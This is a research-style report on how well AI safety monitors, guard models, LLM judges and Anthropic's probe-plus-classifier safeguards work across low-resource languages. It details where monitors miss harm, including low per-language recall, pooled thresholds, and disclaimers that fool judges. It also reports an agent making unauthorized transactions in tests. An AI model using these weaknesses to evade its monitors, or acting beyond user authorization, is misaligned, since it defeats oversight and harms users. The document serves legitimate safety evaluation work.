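Even on such clear cases, nearly half of the guard models had a weighted F1 of 53.1 or less, when random guessing would score 50. The guards came from the Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, PolyGuard, DynaGuard and WildGuard families. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, while the others tended to flag harmless ones. General-purpose models did much better. The best open one, a Qwen model further trained on African-language text, reached 90.6, and most of the commercial models also made few errors of either kind.

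The team then trained its own guard from AfroXLMR, the multilingual model that also did best in the Ethiopian audit. The guard has 270 million parameters, and Azime and colleagues describe it as competitive with models up to 30 times larger. They mainly compare it with Google's ShieldGemma 9B, on both detecting harm and sorting prompts into ten categories of harm. ShieldGemma 9B is a weak baseline, averaging 53.1 on harm detection in the African languages. The small guard also had an advantage because Grok wrote its training prompts in the same way as the test prompts, although the test scenarios were new. The comparison is good evidence that a small model can learn this task in ten African languages when given examples, but weaker evidence of how the guard would handle requests from real users.

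A guard this small takes little compute to run, so it could serve as the first stage in a chain of monitors if it also works outside its own benchmark. Most of the general-purpose models that did well on AfriGuard are far larger.

### Garbled answers that pass for refusals

AfriGuard also tests whether chatbots themselves refuse harmful requests. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) scored safety and language quality separately. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the ten models.

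| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

A weak model asked for something harmful in Wolof may produce broken sentences, switch languages or answer a different question. The user gets no usable help, so a test that only checks for harmful help will count the answer as safe. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and classify it separately from refusals in which the model recognizes the problem. They found it often in African languages, and warn that refusal tests that ignore language quality may overestimate safety in those languages.

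This kind of safety could also disappear even if the safety training doesn't change. If the next version of the model writes better Wolof but still doesn't recognize the request as harmful, it will start giving usable answers. An operator relying on the old refusal rate would get no warning.

Fine-tuning on AfriGuard's examples raised the safety score of Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, from 50.3 to 68.7 in the African languages, as clear refusals replaced some of its garbled responses.

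Choosing a judge was difficult because some candidates refused to grade harmful items. Claude Fable 5 blocked 63% of these items in English and 71% in African languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked 5% in English but 36% in African languages, so its own safeguards depended heavily on the language. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which blocked about 0.1% in both. Human reviewers agreed with at least 87% of its grades in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, but did not check its grades in the other seven languages.

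### Which newer guards researchers have tested

RabakBench first appeared in July 2025, and its current version includes Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, whose technical reports date from October 2025. These two guards took the top two places, well ahead of the older ones, so conclusions about guard models based on WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 would be out of date. UbuntuGuard also tested the two newer guards. AfriGuard compared general-purpose models from 2026 with guards mostly from 2024 and 2025.

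AfriGuard's own small model seems to be the only guard from 2026 with published results on any of the three benchmarks. The newest guards have mostly been tested on other benchmarks, which their developers chose.

### Why developers' averages look better

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 87.1 for detecting harmful requests across 17 languages. The same family of guards scored far lower on two outside tests. The 7-billion-parameter version scored about 60 on UbuntuGuard, partly because it cannot apply supplied policies. The smallest version scored 83.8 on its developers' own test but averaged 51.6 on RabakBench.

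Much of the gap comes from which languages PolyGuard supports. The 17 are mostly European or widely spoken Asian languages such as Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, and none are from sub-Saharan Africa. On RabakBench, the smallest version scored 75.7 in Chinese, which it supports, and averaged about 44 across Singlish, Malay and Tamil. The lower score is understandable because the developers never offered PolyGuard for Malay or Tamil. But someone who sees "multilingual" and a score of 87 on a product page may well not check which languages are supported.

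The test also resembles the training data, because Kumar and colleagues translated both from separate parts of WildGuardMix, an English collection of prompts and answers. They then trained one version of the guard only on the translations and another only on real multilingual conversations with chatbots, and comparing the two shows how much this resemblance helps.

| Training data | Their own translated test (F1) | Outside multilingual tests (F1) | Outside harmful samples (recall) |
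|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 84.95 | 74.56 | 79.79 |
| Real conversations only | 64.69 | 74.63 | 82.26 |

Training on the translations gave a 20-point advantage on the developers' own test but none on outside tests. The set of translations was also over three times as large, but a larger training set would be expected to help on the outside tests too. Other developers now use the same translated test as a benchmark. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for instance, reports a score of 86.1 on it.

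An average score can also hide the gap between English and other languages. On XSafety, an outside benchmark in ten languages, PolyGuard's F1 was 72.1 in English but 35.3 in the others.

Guards can score nearly the same in every language when they have training data in each. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.864 in English and 0.836 in Tamil, the lowest of its 11 languages, for guards trained separately on each language. Similarly, classifiers did well on AfriHate, the collection of African tweets, once they had labelled examples. Tamil itself evidently doesn't prevent a guard from doing well, although a developer's own test can't show how such a guard would do on RabakBench.

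OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the gpt-oss-safeguard models' accuracy on a general-knowledge exam that professionals translated into 14 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model averaged 80.9% and the smaller one 76.8%. The larger model scored between 80% and 86% in 12 of the languages, but 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI states that the exam doesn't directly assess how well the models classify content under a policy, which is their intended use.

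Exam scores give some indication of which languages will cause trouble, but they are a poor basis for choosing a model. The larger model beat the smaller one on the exam in both Swahili and Yoruba, yet scored 26 points lower than it on UbuntuGuard when everything was in the local language. OpenAI also tested classification directly, but does not break those results down by language.

### What translated tests leave out

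Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, of which 27 test safety and ten test general ability. Speakers of the languages wrote all the material for only eight of them. Most of the others mix native text with translated or machine-written text. The reviewers scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine qualities. The safety benchmarks did worst on dialect and the mixing of languages within a message, with an average of 0.44, and 18 of the 27 got zero. (The scores are rough, since a second scorer gave exactly the same mark only 51% of the time.)

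Translation preserves much of what makes a message harmful. When Kumar's team had people judge English messages and their translations separately, the majority verdicts on harm almost always matched. The team checked only 50 items per language, in languages that machines translate well, but an explicit threat probably remains a threat in translation.

Benchmarks adapted from English fall short mostly because they omit harms that the English source never contained. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark in the review, has seven categories of harm that are missing from the standard lists, including regional separatism and supernatural beliefs. Another benchmark, CultureGuard, adapted English examples to India by replacing the US social security number with Aadhaar, the Indian identity number, which made the examples look local but kept the harm an American author had in mind.

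Translators also tend to produce standard written language, so a test translated into Indonesian would cover only the formal version. IndoSafety found that chatbots that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese or Minangkabau.

Test sets translated from English also tend to leave out harmless local phrases, so they don't reveal when guards wrongly flag them. "Jump down MRT track", a reference to Singapore's metro, is a common Singlish way to express frustration, but Chua and colleagues found that most guards treated it as a serious sign of self-harm. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks in the review systematically measure this kind of error.

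The subject matter of RabakBench, UbuntuGuard and AfriGuard is more local than that of most benchmarks, but software translated their Tamil, Yoruba or Swahili text from Singlish or English. Professionals wrote questions for UbuntuGuard in seven languages, but the researchers used only English ones. Translation could make the measured gap between languages too small, because clean, standard sentences with English phrasing are probably easier for a guard than what people really type. It could also make the gap too large, because mistranslated items count as errors by the guard.

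Writing tests in the language itself is slow and expensive, and the writers may not represent all of its speakers. AraSafe collected prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two thirds of them came from Egypt. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *BabelSafe* more cheaply by having language models write directly in each target language, based on that jurisdiction's own AI regulations. Human annotators agreed with 81.6% of the resulting labels. The method relies on models that write the language well, and the 13 versions include Dutch, Korean and Canadian French but no sub-Saharan African language.

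Running the same guards on translated messages and on messages that native speakers wrote about the same subjects would measure the bias directly. None of the three benchmarks includes that comparison for Tamil or any African language.

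## Two tests in which the rarest languages were not always the weakest

Scores on the guard-model benchmarks broadly fell as languages got rarer. Two multilingual tests reported in 2026 fit that pattern poorly. In one, an LLM judge disagreed with people far more often in Japanese than in Swahili. In the other, more than a third of the chatbot configurations were least safe in English.

Only the evidence about LLM judges bears on monitors. A judge does nearly the same job as a monitor, since it reads a request and an answer and decides whether the answer is harmful. Refusal rates measure only how the chatbot itself responds to requests.

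### One judge and ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. The full set had 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Translating them into nine languages produced more than 6,000 new prompts.

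Singapore's institute gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes who knew each language then labelled the answers themselves.

Human labelers judged the chatbots' answers and found 85.1% of one model's and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. On privacy, English scored lower than some other languages, by 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. In some categories in Swahili, the two models were as much as 31 points apart, so a Swahili speaker's safety depended heavily on which model they used.

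The evidence on monitoring comes from comparing the judge with the people.

| Language of the prompt | Judge and people disagreed | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | 62% of answers on one dataset were in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | One annotator; one model answered over 75% of prompts in English |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Some disputes concerned partial leaks of a secret |
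| Farsi | 8.9% | One annotator; 248 prompts |
| French | 8.3% | 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable |
| Korean | 6.7% | Four reviewers often disagreed with each other |
| Swahili, Malay, English | 5% or less | |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | 148 prompts |

Scarcity of text alone does not explain the order of this table, or Swahili would be near the top and French near the bottom. The Japanese and Telugu gaps have since appeared in industry guidance, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). But the percentages are a poor measure of how much harm the judge missed.

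### What a disagreement rate hides

The headline disagreement rates appear to combine disagreements about whether an answer was acceptable with disagreements about whether it was a refusal. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability 97% of the time, so that question alone can't account for the headline rate of 8.3%. They disagreed more often about whether an answer was a refusal. Mislabelling a polite refusal as harmless conversation is an error, but it doesn't let a harmful answer through.

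Japan's chapter allows a closer look, because it gives full counts for 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property.

| Japanese prompts | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, the judge also rejected | 41 | 11 |
| Of these, the judge accepted | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable answers the judge wrongly rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's recall | 51% | 37% |
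| Disagreement on acceptability | 10.0% | 4.8% |
| Disagreement only on whether the answer was a refusal | 21.3% | 18.5% |

As a monitor, this judge caught fewer than half of the bad answers, but it had perfect precision, meaning it never raised a false alarm. The Japanese team therefore called it promising as a screening tool. That is fair for confirming that flagged answers are bad, but the judge is much less useful for determining whether unflagged answers are safe.

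A judge can have a low disagreement rate and still miss most unacceptable answers. The judge missed nearly two thirds of Model 2's unacceptable answers but disagreed with people on acceptability only 4.8% of the time, because there were so few of them. Swahili and Malay could be below the 5% line for the same reason. The report doesn't give equivalent counts for either language, so the judge's recall in those languages is unknown.

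### Warnings followed by help

The judge's most common error was to accept a harmful answer because it opened with a warning that something was illegal or unethical, even though the chatbot then explained it anyway. In one case, the user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The judge accepted the answer as factual and noted its warning, but people rejected it because its tone and detail encouraged the act.

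This also happened in English, where it came up often in disagreements over privacy, so difficulty with rare languages can't be the whole explanation. The judge probably relied too much on how an answer began. In Farsi it recognized a refusal only when it came first, and often overlooked explicit ones further down. Annotators observed that answers in Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite. A judge that looks for "I can't help with that" in the first line will misread such answers, however much text exists in the language.

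The judged responses were often not in the language of the prompt. Both chatbots answered one Telugu prompt, about an unauthorized deepfake advert, entirely in English. One gave a procedure that ended with a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the response because of that section. The exercise counts this as an error in Telugu, although the judge was reading English.

Some of the disagreement was about the guidelines, under which an answer that gave usable details alongside a disclaimer could be acceptable. The annotator for Cantonese followed this rule but found it questionable. An annotator elsewhere who read the guidelines more strictly would have disagreed with the judge more often. Japan's high figure may therefore partly reflect stricter annotators. Measuring how much would require a second group to label the same answers.

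### Swahili in the next exercise

Several features of the exercise could have made the judge look more accurate than it was in some languages. Annotators for the Japanese portion could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, and the sample annotation sheet for Swahili has the verdict beside the column for the human label. People who see a verdict tend to agree with it. The Cantonese and Farsi sets also left out attempts to override instructions, the category that caused the most disagreement in every other language except English.

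The headline results came from a single run per language, and the models are old. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, already described the exercise in February 2025.

The same network of institutes then ran another exercise, in which the results for Swahili were much worse. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, in English and eight other languages. Two judges read a record of everything each agent did. One disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili across most kinds of task. Both judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators.

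This time the organizers kept the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet, after complaints about the previous round. That may explain some of the change in Swahili, but the tasks were also harder and the judges were different models, one of which officially supported only English. The sample was also small. With 156 tasks, a disagreement rate of 30% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Seah and colleagues warn against comparing the two exercises directly. Still, given the later result, the earlier one is weak evidence that judges handle Swahili well.

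Kenya's institute annotated the Swahili answers and, in the later exercise, wrote tasks on fraud. But in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no record of the institute running the models in either exercise. The institutes that led each exercise ran them, so the people best able to judge the Swahili results may not be able to repeat the test on their own.

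Even this much human checking is unusual. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mentioned LLM judges. Only 33 of them used one to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings, and most of those relied on a single judge.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals on a much larger scale. It used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts, each available in ten languages, on which earlier chatbots had done much worse in low-resource languages.

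The researchers tested 16 chatbots from five developers, most of them at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, which produced 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. Its instructions addressed the error from the joint exercise by telling it to count an answer as unsafe if it refused but still gave usable details.

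A raw failure rate can't show why a chatbot failed. It may be weak in general, the prompt may be hard to handle safely in any language, the language may cause trouble across the board, or something may go wrong with that one prompt in that one language. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory, which exam boards use to tell an able student from an easy paper. Their model gives the probability of a safe answer as:

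P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The chatbot's general robustness |
| δ | How much better or worse that chatbot does in one language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely, measured in English |
| γ | How much harder a language makes every prompt, for every chatbot |
| τ | The extra gap for one prompt in one language |
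| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1, δ is 0, a chatbot's robustness is 1 and a prompt's hardness is −1. In English, robustness minus hardness is 2, which makes a safe answer 88% likely. If Swahili adds 0.3 to the hardness of every prompt, the probability falls to 85%. If this particular prompt is a further 1.7 harder in Swahili, perhaps because a key word lost its meaning, the probability falls to 50%.

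The model can separate the effect of a language from the effect of a single prompt because every chatbot answered the same prompts in every language. If nearly all chatbots do slightly worse on most Swahili prompts, the model attributes the drop to the language, and if they do far worse on just one, it attributes the extra drop to that prompt.

Adding 0.3 to the difficulty of Swahili has the same effect as adding 0.3 to the gap of every Swahili prompt. To separate the two, the researchers chose 40 anchor prompts that behaved similarly in all ten languages and held their gaps close to zero. They also assumed that most other gaps are small.

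In simulations, this way of choosing anchors usually beat picking them at random, but it did worse when half of all prompts had gaps in the same direction. The estimates of how hard each language is in general are therefore less reliable than the other results.

The model also ranked safe answers above unsafe ones 87.5% of the time in a language it had no data on. So most of what decides whether a chatbot refuses a given prompt carries over from one language to another.

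### Less safe in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Counting each setting as a separate configuration inflates the number of cases, but the researchers found nearly the same proportion, 6 of 16, when they included each chatbot only once.

Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers in English were unsafe, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often showed the expected order, doing worst in Swahili or Javanese.

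For most of these prompts, the chatbots were more willing to help in English. Grok could instead have understood Bengali too poorly to help, like the chatbots whose garbled answers passed for refusals on AfriGuard, so Zhang and colleagues had another model look for answers that showed a failure to understand. About 2% of answers in the three low-resource languages did, and removing them changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. This check would not catch a chatbot that understood the request but wrote uselessly vague instructions. But the researchers also read 300 pairs of answers by hand and found detailed help in English beside short refusals in the other language.

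Nobody knows why, though the developers may have struck different balances between helpfulness and safety. The pattern also depends on the test. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but that group included eight fewer from Grok and eight more from GPT than before. The chatbots were mostly small, cheap models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers ran no open-weight models themselves.

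These results don't show that monitors work better in Bengali than in English. An operator could pair a chatbot that refuses reliably in Bengali with a guard model that works poorly in the language, and would notice the guard model's weakness only after switching to a chatbot that refuses less often.

Rarity still mattered in other ways. In Javanese, 44% of prompts showed a gap beyond the language's general effect, as did 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Chatbots were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a prompt on one attempt and answering it on another. A test that runs each prompt only once, as the joint exercise did, is therefore least reliable in low-resource languages, where reliable figures are also hardest to find.

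### What mistranslation explains

Automatic scores of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps. Native speakers also rated all the prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and their ratings were even more weakly related to the gaps.

Mistranslation accounted for some of the largest gaps. A question about stealing a car became, in Bengali, one about warming up a car, and "drugs" became "medicine". The chatbots tended to answer these milder questions, and many of their answers counted as unsafe. Among the 50 most extreme gaps, the researchers found six severe mistranslations, when chance would have produced about two. The raters also found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations, although MultiJail's creators had said native speakers wrote them.

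The overall share can be low even though a few cases are drastic, because most prompts had small gaps and adequate translations. Translation errors are probably tolerable when comparing average refusal rates, but they will appear near the top of a list of the worst failures in a language.

Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. Native speakers thought 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps involved a concept or framing that didn't carry over, such as the US social security number. The sample is too small for this to be more than suggestive.

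### How well the judges agreed

The study's check on its judging is the part most relevant to monitors. Two people labelled 30 answers per language, and the researchers compared their labels with GPT-5.2's. Separately, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same 945 answers in each language. The table gives both results as kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Language | People and GPT-5.2 | Three LLM judges |
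|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Italian | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| English | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Vietnamese | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Thai | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Arabic | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Swahili | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Chinese | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Bengali | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Javanese | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The perfect score for Swahili is less impressive than it looks because the researchers relied on Google Translate for that language and five others. Native speakers helped with the remaining three, Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Agreement averaged 0.91 in the six languages that relied on translation and 0.75 in the three with native speakers. With only 30 answers per language, the difference could be chance, but people reading a machine translation may also have missed the same details as the judge.

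The right-hand column is based on far more answers and fits the usual expectation better, with Javanese and Bengali scoring lowest. The decline is modest, though, and Swahili does as well as Arabic and Chinese. Agreement among the judges also doesn't show that they are accurate, because three models with similar training can all accept the same bad answer.

The choice of judge also changed the results. GPT-4o mini's failure rate on the same answers was 6.6% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 9.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

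## The classifiers that guard frontier models

The LLM judges in those two tests graded answers after the chatbots had finished. The classifiers that developers run on their most capable models work while the model is still writing, and they can cut an answer off. They also have a narrower purpose than a hate speech filter. Anthropic built the ones described here to stop people from getting help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company has published a lot about how these classifiers work, but very little about how well they perform in particular languages.

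### A probe first, then a classifier

Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The answer classifier did not receive the prompt, so it could miss a harmful answer that was disguised. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt, then scores the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model generates them. This was more robust but took 50% more compute, so the team looked for a low-compute check to run before it.

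They settled on a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text. For every token, a language model computes thousands of numbers at each of its layers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the activations, *w* the weights and *b* a constant, and σ again turns any number into a probability. The sum inside the brackets is called a logit. The guarded model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no work. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model the team uses as an example, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

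Each label used to train such a probe applies to a whole exchange, even though a dangerous exchange can begin harmlessly. The team therefore gave the most weight in training to the passages the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it would not learn to flag harmless openings. They also averaged the logit over 16 tokens, which stops one odd token from triggering a flag.

The finished system, which the team tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, works in three steps:

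1. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier, which Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system adds 55% of the probe's logit to 45% of the classifier's and blocks the exchange if the total is too high.

Combining the two works well because they tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on attempted attacks were less correlated than the scores of two text classifiers.

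### Cost, refusals and testing

| Design | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for a method of getting the model to answer eight questions about such weapons. A method counted as exposing a serious weakness if it worked on more than five questions and drew out at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design, made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. None of their methods worked on all eight questions.

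The final design clearly saves cost, but it may not be more robust than the intermediate designs. With only one discovery, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 28 per million, which includes the rates of all the other designs. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found methods that worked on most questions against the design with two text classifiers, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

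The refusal rate needs similar caution. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% of the first published version, but their later build of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new architecture. They measured the 0.05% by running the final system on a month of real traffic. That figure includes correct refusals, so the overall false-positive rate can't be much higher. This is far below any rate in the tests of guard models or the Ethiopian audit.

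### Where a language could escape this design

The paper does not break these results down by language or state which languages the training data, the test attacks or the month of traffic contained. The team followed an earlier recipe for generating training data, so the omission is not evidence that the data was all in English.

The design has a clear advantage for low-resource languages because a probe works from the large model's own activations, while a small monitor may handle fewer languages than the large model. If Claude can answer a request in Hausa, the request's meaning is somewhere in Claude's activations. The probe must still detect that meaning with weights learned from examples, and weights that work in English may work less well in Hausa.

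As in any chain of monitors, the larger classifier receives only what the first stage passes on. The logits in the next table are invented. The first stage sends anything it scores above 0 to the larger classifier, and the system blocks anything with a combined score above 2.

| Harmful exchange | Probe | Classifier | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | Blocked |
| Language B, weak signal in the probe | 0.5 | 3 | 1.6 | Allowed |
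| Language B, no signal in the probe | −1 | Not run | | Allowed |
| Language C, weak signal in the classifier | 4 | 1 | 2.7 | Blocked |

In language B, the classifier alone would block the exchange, but the probe's low score either outweighs the classifier's score or keeps the exchange from reaching the classifier. In language C, the combination helps because the probe makes up for the classifier's weakness.

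Thresholds could also hide a gap between languages. During development, the team set them so that the classifiers flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. This limits false alarms across the whole collection, but not necessarily in each language, and it doesn't measure how much harm the classifiers miss in any language. If a language made up 0.5% of the conversations and a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of that language's conversations, the overall rate would rise by only 0.025 percentage points. Vangala and Navya found the same problem when they pooled African languages under one threshold.

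Averaging over 16 tokens may also work differently in languages that a tokenizer splits into many fragments. If Claude's tokenizer splits Amharic as finely as GPT-5's does, 16 tokens of Amharic carry about as much meaning as two tokens of English. A single alarming word could then fill the whole window, which would tend to cause false alarms. This is only a conjecture based on the design, and Cunningham and colleagues report no test of it.

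An exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together, should help when the two are in different languages. In the joint testing exercise, one chatbot answered most Telugu prompts in English, which would give the classifier an English answer to read. This advantage will shrink as models get better at replying in the user's language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes replying in the user's language as Claude's typical behaviour.

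A system can also fail because of bugs in the software around its classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that such bugs could defeat even a perfect classifier. For example, the software might treat a missing score as a pass.

### Sending flagged requests to another model

Claude Fable does not simply refuse when its classifiers flag something. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone, while Mythos has some safeguards lifted and is available to selected organizations. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the current versions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

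In Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic for cybersecurity content and passes what it finds to a trained classifier. The system uses their combined scores to determine whether to block the exchange. When it blocks one, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks that its own automated testers generated, with extra weight on long tasks carried out by agents.

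When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic had tuned them conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests. In August it changed the biology safeguards in a way that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports. (The 5% is not comparable with the 0.05% above, which is a share of queries, not sessions, and comes from a system for a different set of topics.)

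The classifier therefore determines which model a person gets. It fired so consistently on tests of cyber skills that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. If the classifier had low recall in some language, someone planning an attack in that language would keep the stronger model. Where false alarms were common, a patient asking about a lab result would get the weaker model more often than an English speaker would. Publishing the fallback rate for each language could expose the false alarms but not the missed requests, which don't trigger a fallback.

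When a developer hands a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it, a false alarm leaves the user with a worse answer rather than none. The developer can therefore set a lower flagging threshold, which raises recall in every language.

### What the system cards report by language

System cards are the technical reports that developers publish with a new model. The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 includes a test of harmful requests in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The requests cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy.

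Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful requests through the programming interface and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds safety instructions. In a matching set of harmless requests, the model refused none through the programming interface and 0.34% on the website. Anthropic ran all these tests without the probes and offline monitoring it uses in production, so the results describe the model's own refusals.

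The company also pools the seven languages into one figure. If each language had the same number of prompts, which the card doesn't state, one language could have scored as low as 62.7% through the programming interface and 96.7% on the website, with the other six at 100%. Such an extreme split is unlikely, but the programming interface average could hide a much weaker result in one language than the website average could. Neither average covers Swahili, Burmese, Amharic or any other language in which the platforms and guard models did worst.

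| Test | Languages | What the result describes | What is not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++: refusals and attacks | Not stated | Classifiers | Languages of the training data, traffic and attacks |
| Fable 5.1: harmful and harmless requests | Seven | The model's refusals | Separate results for each language |
| Fable 5.1: recall on harmful cyber requests | Not stated | Classifiers | Languages of the examples |
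| Fable 5.1: attacks by outside testers | Not stated | The model with its safeguards | Languages of the prompts |
| gpt-oss-safeguard: translated exam | 14 | General knowledge | Accuracy at classifying content in each language |

The third row is the most relevant to monitoring. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning that they caught essentially all of the harmful examples. Facebook's monitoring in Myanmar lacked a recall figure like this, but the figure here is a single number for all the examples. The outside testers also had little success. One firm sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours without getting a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, and an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful information on only 2 of 200 questions.

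OpenAI similarly tests the model separately from its safeguards. The main tests of harmful requests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use difficult conversations drawn from real use, sorted by type of harm, and run without OpenAI's system-level safeguards. The tests against fixed and adaptive attacks also target the model alone. Good scores on these tests are weak evidence of how well the classifiers work, which OpenAI describes as an additional layer that makes harmful help much harder to obtain. OpenAI did publish results by language for gpt-oss-safeguard, its openly available classifier, but only on a general-knowledge exam.

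Anthropic and OpenAI may have measured their classifiers in dozens of languages without publishing the results. Some secrecy would be reasonable, because a table of recall by language would show attackers which languages to try first. A developer could avoid that by giving the full results to outside evaluators and publishing only the lowest recall, without naming the language.

### Four places where language enters an agent's work

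An AI agent carries out tasks with software tools, so a monitor has to follow more than one prompt and one answer. OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour, both for customers and for its own staff. Inside the company, the monitoring also covers the model's written reasoning and alerts people who can stop the work. Text in a low-resource language can enter at four points.

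| Entry point | What the monitor needs to understand |
|---|---|
| User messages | What the user asked for, allowed or ruled out |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the text contains instructions aimed at the agent |
| Tool outputs | Warnings, errors and limits on access |
| Messages between agents | What one agent is asking another to do |

**User messages** matter even when the agent's actions are easy to read. A payment command looks the same whether the user writes in English or Oromo, but whether the user authorized it depends on what they wrote. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks designed to tempt the agent into mistakes. Astra made unauthorized transactions in 6.8% of the relevant cases, and in 4.3% when it had instructions about when to ask for approval. To detect these cases, a monitor has to distinguish "yes, go ahead" from "not until Friday". If it misreads the user's language,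 it can miss a violation or report an action the user approved.

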